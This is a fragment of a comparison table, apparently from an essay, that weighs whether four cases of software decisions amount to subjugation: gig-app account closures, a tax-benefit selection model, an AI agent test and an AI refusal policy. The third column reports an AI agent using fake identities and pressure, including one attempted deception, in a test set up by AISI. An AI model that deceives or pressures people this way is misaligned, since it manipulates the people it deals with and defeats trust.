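| What can they no longer do? | Earn through the app | Pay for childcare, and in many cases rent | Nothing | Nothing they could do before |
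| By what means? | Software closes accounts for the company | A model selects parents; officials and the law do the rest | Fake identities and pressure | A refusal under the company's rule |
| Compared with what baseline? | A working account, or a fair hearing | What the law owed them, or no benefit at all | No contact from the agent | August 2026, or the selected users |
| Can they contest it or leave? | Yes, but slowly; leaving depends on other work | On paper only; no other tax authority | Yes, by refusing | They can go elsewhere; no outside review |
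| Does it last? | Days to permanently; the length is disputed | Years | 34.5 hours | Until OpenAI changes the rule |
| Subjugation by list? | Not shown | Yes, for those hit hardest | No | No |
| Subjugation by domination? | Yes, by the company | Yes, by the state | No | No, unless people come to depend on it |
| Subjugation by distorted belief and desire? | Not shown | No | No; one attempted deception | No |
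| The software's share | Large for drivers whom a fair hearing would have cleared | Large in who suffered, small in how much | Nearly all of the attempt, under conditions AISI set | Applies a human rule |
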